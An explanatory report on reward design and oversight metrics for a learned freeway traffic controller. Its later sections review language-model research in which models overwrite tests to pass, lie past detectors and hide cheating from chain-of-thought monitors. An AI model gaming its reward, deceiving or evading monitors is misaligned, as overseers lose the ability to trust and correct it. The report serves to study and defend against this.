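The simulation covers only 800 metres of freeway, so it cannot provide either measurement of the last outcome for training. Both measurements are therefore for oversight, unless the designers extend the simulation.

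The controller's observations and the average velocity its operators use to judge it should come from different instruments where possible. In the sketch, lidar, radar and cameras on the automated cars supply the observations. If they also supply the average velocity, a blocked camera can distort both. A blocked camera doesn't affect wire loops in the road surface, which register passing vehicles.

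### Six questions about each metric

With the list in hand, designers can put each metric through the same questions:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the controller affect it? | Any role is possible | Record it only as background, like rainfall |
| Does it respond soon enough to learn from? | Reward or limit is possible | Oversight, or find a faster measurement |
| Can it improve without the outcome? | Reward it only with a check on that gap | Reward |
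| Is there a level it must never cross? | Limit | Reward or oversight |
| Is it already a function of what is rewarded? | It can't serve as a check | Oversight is possible |
| If it is rewarded, does a separate check remain? | Reward | Find a second measurement first |

Almost every metric can improve even when the outcome it is meant to track does not, so this possibility alone doesn't rule out rewarding a metric. But the designer should be able to describe how this would happen, and should have another measurement that would get worse if it did.

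The answers can conflict. Crashes should have a limit, but they are too rare to show quickly whether a policy stays within it, so it is better to limit short times to collision instead.

The choice is harder when an outcome has only one affordable measurement, because it can't both train the controller and check it. If the controller could seriously damage the outcome, it is better to put that measurement in the reward and pay for a second one on a small sample. For example, timing 1% of 2,000 vehicles an hour gives 400 trips in 20 hours. If trip times have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the sample average will usually be within 24 seconds of the true one. Trips through the same jam resemble each other, so the real precision is somewhat lower, but still enough to detect a blocked ramp.

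*Correlated Proxies* raises the objection that limits only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and their weights. This objection is fair if every outcome needs its own limit, but it is weaker for the few outcomes with an obvious standard, such as the rate of dangerous approaches before the controller was introduced.

### Auditing the Project Flow list

Four of the six oversight metrics in the sketch are mathematically related. In steady traffic, the number of vehicles in a region equals the number entering per second times the average number of seconds they stay. If one vehicle enters every two seconds and each stays for 80 seconds, there are 40 inside. Since flow equals density times speed, average speed and throughput together determine density and mean time in the region.

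Suppose traffic on the 800 metres averages 10 m/s, and two new policies both raise this to 16 m/s. One lets as many vehicles through as before, and the other lets in a fifth fewer:

| Metric | Before | Faster, same throughput | Faster, fewer let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Throughput (vehicles/hour) | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,440 |
| Mean time in region (seconds) | 80 | 50 | 50 |
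| Density (vehicles/km) | 50 | 31 | 25 |

The last column shows three improvements and one deterioration, and the policy that keeps drivers out has the better density. The three improvements provide much less evidence than they seem to, because the mean time follows from the speed, and the density follows from the speed and the throughput.

The whole list looks like this, assuming that the reward stays as it is in the sketch:

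| Metric | Overlap with the reward | How it can improve for a bad reason | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average velocity | Almost complete below 25 m/s | Keep cars out | Already rewarded, so not a check |
| Mean time in region | Heavy | Delay drivers before they enter | Extend it to include the entry queue |
| Throughput | Small | Favour the busy entrance | Oversight |
| Density | Partial | Keep cars out | Read it only next to throughput |
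| Longest time in region | Partial | Delay drivers before they enter | Oversight |
| Episode length | Direct, through the constant of 25 per step | Avoid crashes by admitting few cars | Replace it with crashes and near misses per kilometre |

Throughput is the most useful of the six. In the sketch, Caltrans expects that a controlled stretch of 1,000 metres or more might improve throughput and congestion but not the rewarded metrics, which suggests that throughput can change independently of the reward.

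These roles depend on the reward. If designers follow the evidence from the simulated merge by rewarding outflow instead of speed, average velocity replaces throughput as a check. They need to repeat the audit whenever they change the reward.

They also need to repeat it when they change the region. In the sketch's invented history, engineers lengthen the simulated stretch from 500 to 800 metres. At 10 m/s, this alone raises the mean time in the region from 50 to 80 seconds, so comparing mean times from before and after the change would be meaningless.

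The longest time adds information that an average hides, but it tends to grow with the number of vehicles observed, so operators can't use it to compare an hour with a day. They could also report the time that the slowest 1% of vehicles exceed. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, one hour's figure would depend on 18 drivers.

The sketch lacks several measurements. Gilbert and colleagues warn of gridlock along Telegraph Avenue and unstable traffic on the freeway leading up to the controlled stretch, but the sketch has no metric for queues in either place. They also warn that buses, motorcycles and heavy vehicles may get unequal access, and checking for this requires separate figures for each type of vehicle. In the invented changelog, officials add such figures for diesel vehicles. Diesel density and throughput then both fall because the trucks have moved to residential streets. Under the original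 list, the lower density would count as an improvement.

Engineers also have no number for the stop-and-go waves that the controller is supposed to remove, so they judge them from graphs. The spread of speeds that Stern and colleagues used on the ring would be easy to add, but the sketch's reward doesn't contain it.

### Testing independence with data

Two metrics with unrelated formulas may still be correlated in practice, so designers should not only compare formulas but also test each proposed check on simulated traffic.

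Cui and colleagues' merge results already allow such a test. They trained one policy on the Flow library's reward and another on average speed. Traffic moved almost equally fast under both, but the policy trained on average speed let a fifth fewer vehicles through. A check on speed ought to separate these two policies, and throughput does. Mean time on the 700 metres is about 37 seconds for one and 36 for the other, so it doesn't separate them. Density works out at about 25 and 20 vehicles per kilometre, which separates them but favours the policy that kept more drivers out.

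Most designers won't start with such a convenient pair. They can first run the starting policy, such as simulated human driving, and the trained policy for 100 simulated hours each, and compute the correlation between the rewarded metric and the proposed check under each policy. If the correlation is nearly perfect under both, the check probably adds little. If it is strong under the starting policy and weak under the trained one, training has weakened the correlation, as happens with average speed and commute time in *Correlated Proxies*. The paper's explanation is that designers usually choose a reward that captures their objective within the range of behaviour they imagine.

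Designers should compare the averages as well as the correlations. A trained policy could make every commute ten minutes longer while the faster hours still had the shorter commutes. The correlation would stay strong even though the policy was much worse.

The next step is to train stronger policies, with larger networks or longer training, and plot both metrics against policy strength. Pan and colleagues' velocity reward looked harmless with small networks and failed only with larger ones, so agreement between the metrics at one network size is weak evidence that they will agree at larger sizes.

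If a check keeps agreeing with the reward, the reward may be good, or the check may miss the same faults. Planting a fault can help tell which. For example, an engineer can write a simple controller that stops an automated car at the entrance, run it, and see which metrics get worse. If the check doesn't respond to the planted fault, its agreement with the reward is no reason to trust the reward.

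Engineers can't plant faults that they haven't thought of, but they can have a computer search for them. If R is the return from the rewarded metric and M is the proposed check, with higher values better for both, they can train a test policy to maximise

R − βM

where β (beta) sets how strongly training pushes the check down. For average speed and throughput, this search would probably find a policy that keeps the road fast by keeping it empty. If the search finds nothing, the two metrics may be tied together, or the search may be too weak.

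Such a search looks for two policies that the metrics rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues call the existence of such a pair hackability, and finding one means that the check contains extra information. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone doesn't show whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) automates a related search for language models. One model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores by exploiting flaws in a learned reward, and another, the Auditor, learns to recognise when it does. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good, so labelling them all as cheating would mislead the Auditor. The method therefore gives most weight to answers that outscore the one people preferred and differ from it in a direction that doesn't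 match people's preferences. A traffic search would have the same problem, since an unfamiliar policy with a high speed may be a good one, and someone has to look at the vehicles' movements or the door-to-door times to find out.

### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

These tests all require a trained policy. Designers can also compare rewards before training, by asking people to rank some recorded behaviour and checking whether the reward ranks it the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what happened in one run, and the coefficient is

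(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would prefer to stay parked. The reward matches most people's preferences on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

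The Project Flow reward gets the same score on four similar cases. Ignoring discounting and the headway penalty, its returns are:

| Recorded run | Return | A person's likely rank |
|---|---|---|
| A full hour at 20 m/s | 360,000 | 1 |
| A full hour at 9 m/s | 162,000 | 2 |
| Half an hour at 20 m/s, then a crash | 180,000 | 3 |
| A crash at the tenth step | 200 | 4 |

The reward gets only the middle two in the wrong order. Without the early crash, which any sensible reward would rank last, two pairs agree and one doesn't, and the coefficient drops to 0.33. The reward hasn't changed, so a designer can raise the coefficient just by adding easy comparisons. The coefficient also treats all disagreements as equally serious, so ranking a crash above a slow hour lowers it as much as swapping two good hours that differ by a few seconds.

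Designers often add terms to a reward to speed up learning, and a useful score shouldn't change if these terms leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Potential-based shaping, one family of such terms, adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step, where Φ (phi) is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over an unending run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(first state). If Φ is minus the number of queued cars, a run that starts with 40 queued cars gains 40 points however the controller drives. Muslimani and colleagues prove that every such term is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the compared runs have the same distribution of starting states, so a designer shouldn't mix recordings that start in a jam with ones that start on an empty road.

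A user study tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid world in which a simulated creature has to find food but can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw 12 runs ranked by an expert's preferences and then chose between pairs of rewards. In one condition they saw only the rewards, in another they also saw the coefficients, and in a third they also had a graph comparing the rankings.

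| Condition | Chose the reward that trained better policies | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a graph | 95% | 1.83 |

These gains are large for such a simple number, and they are statistically significant despite the small sample. Participants also spent less time choosing on average, but that difference was not significant and doesn't account for the time someone would need to rank the runs.

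However, the "expert" was the task's own evaluation metric, the number of steps without hunger, and the researchers used the same metric to decide which reward had trained better policies. The study is good evidence that the coefficient helps people find a reward that agrees with a known metric, but much weaker evidence that it helps them find one that agrees with what people want when there is no metric for that.

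The choice of recordings matters at least as much. In the grid world, coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200, but Muslimani and colleagues warn that runs covering only a narrow range of behaviour can miss disagreements outside it. A velocity reward could score well on recordings of human drivers because they rarely block a ramp. Designers should include recordings from partly trained policies and leave some measurements of the trained policy out of the ranking.

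### Rewards written without any driving

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the coefficient to evaluate a method that needs no recordings. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss a task and write a small set of features, such as average speed or the number of short gaps. The method then invents pairs of results, such as a fast hour with many short gaps and a slower one with few, and collects a judgment of which is better. It calculates a weight for each feature from these judgments and uses the weighted sum as the reward.

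One of their three test cases is Flow's simulated highway. Each test had a target reward for the methods to reproduce. A separate language model turned a summary of the target into the kind of description of objectives a careful person might supply. The researchers compared their method with direct prompting, which asks a language model to write a reward from the same description. When the target was average speed alone, both did well, with coefficients of 0.95 for their method and 0.94 for direct prompting. When the target combined speed, safe gaps and gentle acceleration, direct prompting reached 0.27 and their method was close to zero.

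The traffic result is an exception. In nearly all settings, which also included insulin dosing and pandemic policy, the paper's method came closer to the target than direct prompting did. With the same kind of description, it raised the coefficient from direct prompting's 0.27 to 0.85 for one insulin target, but only from 0.79 to 0.89 for the other. The averages cover only three repetitions. Even so, a single objective was easy to put into words but a mixture of three was not, and most real traffic rewards are mixtures.

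Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on the rewards they produced, because training in these simulators takes a lot of compute. They argue that the coefficient is still a strong measure because it covers the ranking of all the recorded runs, not just the best. But their 500 evaluation runs came from policies trained on the target reward. A policy trained on the new reward might behave in ways that none of those runs contain, so a high coefficient is no evidence against reward hacking, and oversight has to check for it.

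A by-product of their method is a list of outcomes that need an oversight metric. These are the objectives the facilitator discards because the controller's observations can't measure them. On CA-24, they might include noise in residential streets.

### Learning a reward from a stated metric

Sometimes people can state exactly how they will score a finished policy, but the score is hard to use in training because it applies only to whole runs. In *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, Weng and Tan (2023) train a neural network to divide such a score into rewards for individual steps. They alternate between adjusting the network until its rewards reproduce the scores of recent runs and training the policy on those rewards, which produces new runs to score.

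They tested it on a task from a 2020 driving competition, with the score

0.4 × A × (1 − B) + 0.1 × (1 − C) + 0.5 × D

A is the share of routes completed without a serious violation such as a crash, and B is the time used as a share of the maximum. C is the average distance from the centre of the lane as a share of half the road's width, and D is the share of the route covered. The learned reward led to higher scores than the hand-written rewards of the competition's winner and runner-up.

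A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better driving. A car that completes every route safely but uses all the time allowed has A = 1, B = 1 and D = 1. If it keeps to the centre of its lane, it scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. A car that drives the same way but always crashes just before the finish has A = 0 and D close to 1, so it also scores almost 0.6. The method removes the work of translating a metric into a reward, but it also trains the controller on any fault in the metric.

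It also means the metric can no longer serve as a check. The scores train the reward network, and at the end of each round the method creates several candidate policies and keeps the one with the highest score. Qian and colleagues then report the final policies on the same metric. This is reasonable in a competition, where the score is the goal. On a road, the operators would also need measurements that the score doesn't contain, such as hard braking by nearby drivers. Reporting A on its own would show whether the policy had accepted more crashes to cover more distance, but training would still have optimised A.

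The same caution applies to a measure of how a task gets done. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot that had to push a package gently to a target. Rewards written by people or by an earlier automated method that used only numerical feedback led the robot to kick or throw the package. Throwing counted as success because the package arrived. In the paper's method, a language model that can interpret video watches the robot, scores each part of the task and revises the reward.

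Lee and colleagues report task success separately from how well the behaviour followed the instructions. On the humanoid tasks, their method succeeded about as often as the earlier automated method, but its behaviour followed the instructions better. The success rate alone would not have shown this difference. They used GPT-5 to select rewards and GPT-4.1 to rate the results. Using two models is better than using one for both tasks, but these two come from the same company and may miss the same faults, so people should still watch a sample of the videos.

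## How an oversight metric gets optimised anyway

A metric left out of the reward formula can still affect training, because engineers can use it to choose between policies. Leakage is any route by which an oversight metric influences which policy people train or choose. Most leakage happens when engineers make decisions after reading the metric.

### Four routes from the metric to the policy

Policies don't improve steadily during training, so engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and choose one later. Suppose they have 20 checkpoints, each of which would serve 1,800 vehicles an hour on average, and they test each one once. If chance differences between test runs have a standard deviation of 2%, or 36 vehicles, the best of the 20 readings will on average be 1.87 standard deviations too high. That checkpoint will appear to serve about 1,867 vehicles an hour, 3.7% more than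 average, when it is no better than the others. The error grows slowly with the number of checkpoints:

| Equally good checkpoints compared | Apparent advantage of the best |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% |

The outflow reward beat the Flow library's reward by 4.6% on the simulated merge. Cui and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each policy, which makes chance differences much smaller, but a team that ran one test per checkpoint could measure a gain that large by chance.

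Real checkpoints usually differ in quality. If their true throughput varies with a standard deviation of 1%, the one with the best reading appears 4.2% better than average but is really 0.8% better. Choosing by throughput is therefore still worthwhile, but reporting the winning reading as the policy's performance overstates it.

Engineers also tune the weights in a reward, such as the α on the Project Flow headway penalty. If a team trains policies with ten values of α and keeps the value that gives the best throughput, the ten training runs together are a search that optimises throughput. Besides lucky runs, this search can select policies that exploit the metric. If one value of α produces a policy that fills the exit from the main road and starves the ramp, that policy may well have the best throughput. Knox and colleagues list trial-and-error tuning as a warning sign, but it is common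 in careful work too. *Correlated Proxies*, for example, reported each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward.

A third route is to stop training when the oversight metric looks good. Suppose engineers test a policy after every update and stop at the first reading that is 3% above its starting level. With 2% noise, a policy that never improves has about a 7% chance of reaching that level in any one test, and a 97% chance of doing so at least once in 50 tests. The stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues derived avoids this problem because it doesn't use a held-out metric.

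The last route, and the hardest to close, is that someone sees a poor reading, adds a term to the reward, retrains the policy and measures again. People should do this, since there is little point in measuring something that nobody acts on. But if ten revisions in a row achieve nothing, and each new policy has a 10% chance of passing the check by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. A pass on the tenth attempt is therefore much weaker evidence than a pass on the first. The engineers may also have repaired only the faults that the metric can detect.

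These routes also occur in ordinary machine learning, where engineers test the result on a holdout, which is data kept out of training. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives as examples reporting only the best of many predictors, tuning settings, checking when to stop, and decisions by an analyst who has seen earlier results. If the engineers fix all the candidates in advance, they can correct for the number of comparisons. That correction fails when each candidate depends on the results of the previous ones, as in the third and fourth routes above.

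### One metric for choosing, another for the final check

The simplest remedy is to evaluate the chosen checkpoint on a different run from the one used to choose it. If the engineers rerun the winning checkpoint with new random arrivals, its expected throughput is 1,800 vehicles an hour and the apparent 3.7% gain disappears. A new run is easy to do in a simulator.

A fresh simulator run removes the luck from a score but keeps the simulator's errors. Catching those errors requires a different metric for the final check, preferably one measured with a different instrument. At the CA-24 exit, engineers could reward outflow, choose among checkpoints by the simulated queue at each entrance, and keep door-to-door travel times on the real road for the final check.

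The team should look at the door-to-door times only after settling on a policy. If the policy then fails, they could discard it and start again without using what they have learned, but few teams would. More likely, they will look at which trips took too long and change the reward. That is sensible, but it makes the door-to-door times a selection metric, so the next policy needs a new final check, or at least new trips. This is slow if each sample takes weeks to collect, so it matters how many times a team can use the same data before it stops being a fair test.

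### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues give a method for this, called Thresholdout. The engineers may use the training data however they like, but only an algorithm has access to the holdout. Suppose they replay many days of recorded vehicle arrivals in a simulator, using half the days for training and half as the holdout. They submit a policy, and the algorithm compares its average score on the two sets of days. It reports only that the averages are close if they are, and otherwise returns the holdout average with random noise added.

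The engineers learn so little from each answer that they can hardly tailor a policy to the days in the holdout. If the samples are independent, the number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the engineers overfit grows no faster than the square of that size.

A related method from the same paper, SparseValidate, makes it easier to see why short answers help. Take as the score the share of days on which no queue lasted longer than ten minutes. For a single policy fixed in advance, the chance that the average over n independent days is too high by 5 percentage points or more is at most

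e^(−2 × n × 0.05²)

Keeping this chance below one in a thousand takes 1,382 days of data. If the engineers first ask ten pass-or-fail questions about other policies, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers, and each could lead them to a different final policy. Adding up the risk over all of these sequences makes the bound 1,024 times larger, so the test now needs 2,768 days of data, about twice as many, to keep the chance below one in a thousand.

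More detailed answers increase the number of days needed. A throughput reading that could be any of 2,048 whole numbers counts as much as eleven pass-or-fail answers. Fewer days are needed when the answers are predictable. If the engineers may ask 100 questions but have to stop at the second failure, only 5,051 sequences of answers are possible, and 3,088 days are enough. A team that expects most of its policies to pass can therefore check often, provided it sees only whether each policy passed.

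The drawback is that engineers can't tell from a "fail" what went wrong. They have to use the training days to find out whether the problem is at the ramp or on the main road.

The guarantee also requires independent samples, and days of traffic aren't quite independent. Roadworks can affect a whole month, so 300 recorded days may be worth far fewer independent ones. Engineers also can't replay a day on the real road with a different policy. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution and bases each question on earlier answers.

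The method protects the average of a given metric but doesn't test whether the metric is a good one, which is its most important limit for this report. A policy that raises average speed by blocking the ramp will do so on the training days, the holdout days and every later day, so its speed will pass the test every time.

### Putting a monitor in the reward

Leakage through people is slow, because someone has to read the metric and make a decision. Some developers of language models have put the check directly into the reward. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor is a second program that reads the reasoning or the answer and flags signs of cheating.

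In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever a monitor found a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. At low optimisation pressure, the resulting models were more capable and better behaved. At higher pressure, the models still cheated at a significant rate but their reasoning no longer revealed it, so the monitor lost much of its value.

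Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that this outcome depends on the conditions. They built about 65,000 examples in which a model can answer a question truthfully or with a lie, and trained a lie detector on the internal activity of a language model, using a small part of the examples. The detector then influenced the scores for the rest, with 2 for a lie that it missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. If the detector catches a share p of the lies, a lie is worth on average

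2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

The expected score for lying is less than 1, the score for telling the truth, whenever p, the chance that the detector catches a lie, is more than a third. So the detector doesn't have to be very good to make lying a losing strategy, if p stays fixed. But training can lower p, and a model whose lies the detector misses still gets the highest score.

When models were trained by producing new answers and learning from their scores, some ended up lying undetected more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies at the start, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Training on a fixed set of answers, which involves much less exploration, held the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. *Correlated Proxies* found a similar effect of penalties in traffic, where penalising departures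 from ordinary driving made average speed a usable reward.

A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to whether it will keep working during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes experiments in which a 4-billion-parameter language model could cheat on programming problems by overwriting the tests. The researchers compared real monitors with simulated ones that gave the correct answer except in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random. Simulated monitors that were wrong 10% or 30% of the time suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy.

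The rewards in that experiment explain why 10% random error is tolerable. A program that ran earned 0.5 and passing the tests earned another 3. With a penalty of 3 for each flagged attempt, a model that cheats and gets caught 90% of the time earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and draws an undeserved penalty 10% of the time, so it earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

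When a monitor's errors have no pattern, honesty earns more reward, and the model can't learn to exploit the errors. A real monitor makes its mistakes on particular kinds of answer. Training can shift the model towards those answers, and then the 90% figure no longer holds.

Keeping a monitor out of the reward protected it less than one would hope. In the first three runs, training against one language-model judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43%, and reduced the accuracy of three other judges that played no part in the training by 34%, 33% and 30%. These estimates are rough (the interval for the first of the three runs is 19% to 50%), and stronger judges might lose less accuracy, but the result is what one would expect if the judges share most of their errors.

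Other results in the same study are more encouraging. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, even though all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. In a medical task, the model could cheat by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. A better judge with a lower flagging threshold, combined with easier training problems, reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, where the model cheated by inventing facts, a naive judge had no effect, but the improved one stopped the cheating completely.

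Good behaviour after training doesn't show that the monitor still works, though. The researchers built one detector from examples of cheating in three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the detector in the reward, it suppressed the cheating and kept working. In seven new runs it also suppressed cheating, but the models learned to lower its readings. An operator would have been satisfied with those seven models but left with a weaker detector for checking the next one.

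The researchers also tried discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them, so that the model never learned from them. With detectors that read the model's internal activity, this kept the model from learning to lower the readings, although cheating that the detectors had missed from the start continued. It didn't help with judges that read the answers.

### Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

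One response to these results is to leave the chain of thought out of the reward and use it only for oversight, but it can get into the reward by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case at OpenAI, where the programs that grade a model's work had access to its reasoning during part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. According to the review, the same thing happened at Anthropic in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

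OpenAI investigated and concluded that the damage was probably small. Access to the reasoning hardly changed the grader's scores, and a general measure of how much the chain of thought reveals stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer, who works for an independent AI safety organisation, mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news had caused him.

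The remaining concern is that a general measure can miss rare changes. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only in those attempts. That is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 attempts in a million (the review gives 150, apparently a slip). The general measure would hardly move, but over a very large training run the model might still learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning. OpenAI's own experiments are some evidence against this. Almost all of them applied more of this pressure than any released model had received, without substantial changes in the properties they tracked. Those properties didn't include rare admissions, which might respond faster. The reviewer thought such damage plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%.

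Even a perfectly enforced ban on rewarding an oversight metric might not stop it from being optimised. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on a model's final answers alone can make its reasoning less informative. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because the answer follows from the reasoning, safe-looking answers tend to come after safe-looking reasoning, and rewarding the answer reinforces both. The paper proposes two changes to training that reduce the problem.

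It is still unclear how general the effect is. The researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that an earlier version, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), used a single task and a way of cheating that took little or no reasoning. A study from March 2026, described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, points the other way. In it, models tried to follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word, and GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of long chains. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check had reduced this ability more than tenfold, so training on answers doesn't always give a model more control over its reasoning.

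Half a year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra described keeping the chain of thought monitorable as a core research goal, but reported that monitorability had fallen from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

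In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions, and it evaded monitors mostly in tests where OpenAI told it to try, so the weaker signal doesn't mean that Astra behaves worse. But the signal did weaken, even though OpenAI worked to keep it informative.

The overview doesn't give a cause. One candidate is the spillover from answers to reasoning. Another is that developers train new models partly on text from older ones, which Redwood Research suggests could pass on uninformative reasoning. A signal can also weaken for reasons unrelated to reward. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried that if other companies adopt Astra's type of architecture and take it further, it could lead to models whose reasoning people can't read at all. They didn't necessarily blame the architecture for Astra's own decline.

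Withholding a signal from training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working, so developers have begun to test it. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment, and that it no longer relies on any single safeguard. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an outside research organisation, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Apollo will publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

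### How much of this applies to traffic

A language model writes the chain of thought that its monitor reads, so training changes that signal at its source. A traffic controller has no chain of thought, and a wire loop in the road registers a passing car whatever the controller has learned. Training can make the loop's count or speed reading stop reflecting people's journeys only by changing the traffic, for example by speeding cars up just as they cross the loop.

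That leaves a controller fewer ways to defeat a check, and a small policy that outputs one acceleration per car has fewer still. Evasion as elaborate as the language models' therefore seems unlikely on a freeway, but a controller doesn't need an elaborate strategy. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, stopping one car on the ramp was enough, and larger networks found this strategy where smaller ones hadn't. None of the experiments with monitors involved vehicles, so the comparison rests on the structure of the problem, not on direct evidence.

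The finding about random errors probably carries over best. Suppose one sensor misses 10% of vehicles at random, and another misses only 2%, but every vehicle it misses is a truck in the right-hand lane. The second sensor is more accurate on today's traffic but riskier to reward or select on, because a policy can improve the sensor's reading by changing what happens to those trucks. A policy can't exploit the first sensor's random misses. When engineers choose a sensor for a metric that will be under optimisation pressure, they should therefore check which vehicles it misses before checking how many.

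Traffic metrics can lose their value in the same way as the three judges outside the reward. Metrics from one simulator share its errors, so training that exploits only one of them can make several less useful.

Leakage through the engineers works the same way whatever system they are tuning. The 3.7% in the checkpoint example depends on the number of checkpoints and the noise, and would be the same for a language model, a traffic light or a hand-written rule with one adjustable constant. This kind of leakage is probably the larger danger for most traffic teams, because it doesn't require a capable policy and happens during ordinary, conscientious work.

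Accidental optimisation of an oversight metric is also easy to look for. OpenAI discovered its accidental grading by building a system to scan past training runs for it. A traffic team can search the reward code, the stopping rule and the script that ranks checkpoints for the name of each oversight metric. It can also keep a dated record of who looked at the final check and what they changed afterwards. If a metric turns up in any of those places, the team needs a different one, or at least fresh data, to judge the next policy.

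## Monitoring the deployed controller and acting on the results

Once a controller runs on a real road, its operators can't rerun the same morning without it, so they have to judge it against other days, other places or a forecast. Each of these comparisons can mislead, and a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. The operators should therefore decide before launch what they will compare and what result would make them act.

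### What to settle before deployment

For the CA-24 exit, these decisions might look like this:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | A year of readings from before the launch |
| Threshold | Throughput 5% below the baseline for the same season |
| Reporting interval | Collisions the same day, throughput every six weeks |
| Breakdown | Each entrance and nearby street, with cars, buses and trucks counted separately |
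| Readers | A named engineer at Caltrans and one in each affected city |
| Power to stop the controller | The engineer on duty, without waiting for a meeting |

In their Project Flow sketch, Gilbert and colleagues use average traffic conditions before the launch as the baseline, and have Caltrans meet with the public works departments of Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks. The departments can contest the controller's performance at these meetings. A "significant" shift in an oversight metric can also prompt a review, but Gilbert and colleagues leave the numerical threshold for Caltrans and the departments to agree on. They also don't name anyone who can switch the controller off between meetings.

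### One hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, a research project called CIRCLES tested traffic smoothing with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the learned controller. It ran on Nissan Rogues with people at the wheel, and changed only two settings of each car's own adaptive cruise control, the maximum speed and the following gap. The reward at each step was

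r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_plan)² − c₃E − c₄I

Here a is the car's acceleration, v is its speed, and v_plan is a speed suggested by a central server that uses live traffic data. E is the average fuel consumption of the car and the simulated human drivers behind it. I equals 1 if the gap to the car ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ are weights.

The researchers reached this reward after several failures. Their first version penalised only the automated car's own fuel use and acceleration, and simulated cars crashed because crashing ended the penalties. The second added the constant of 1 per step and a penalty for extreme gaps. The crashes continued, and even when the automated car saved fuel, the traffic as a whole did not. The third version also counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind, over a longer horizon. The crashes stopped and simulated fuel economy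 rose by 20%, but the car kept the largest gap the rules allowed, so the researchers added a small penalty for gap size.

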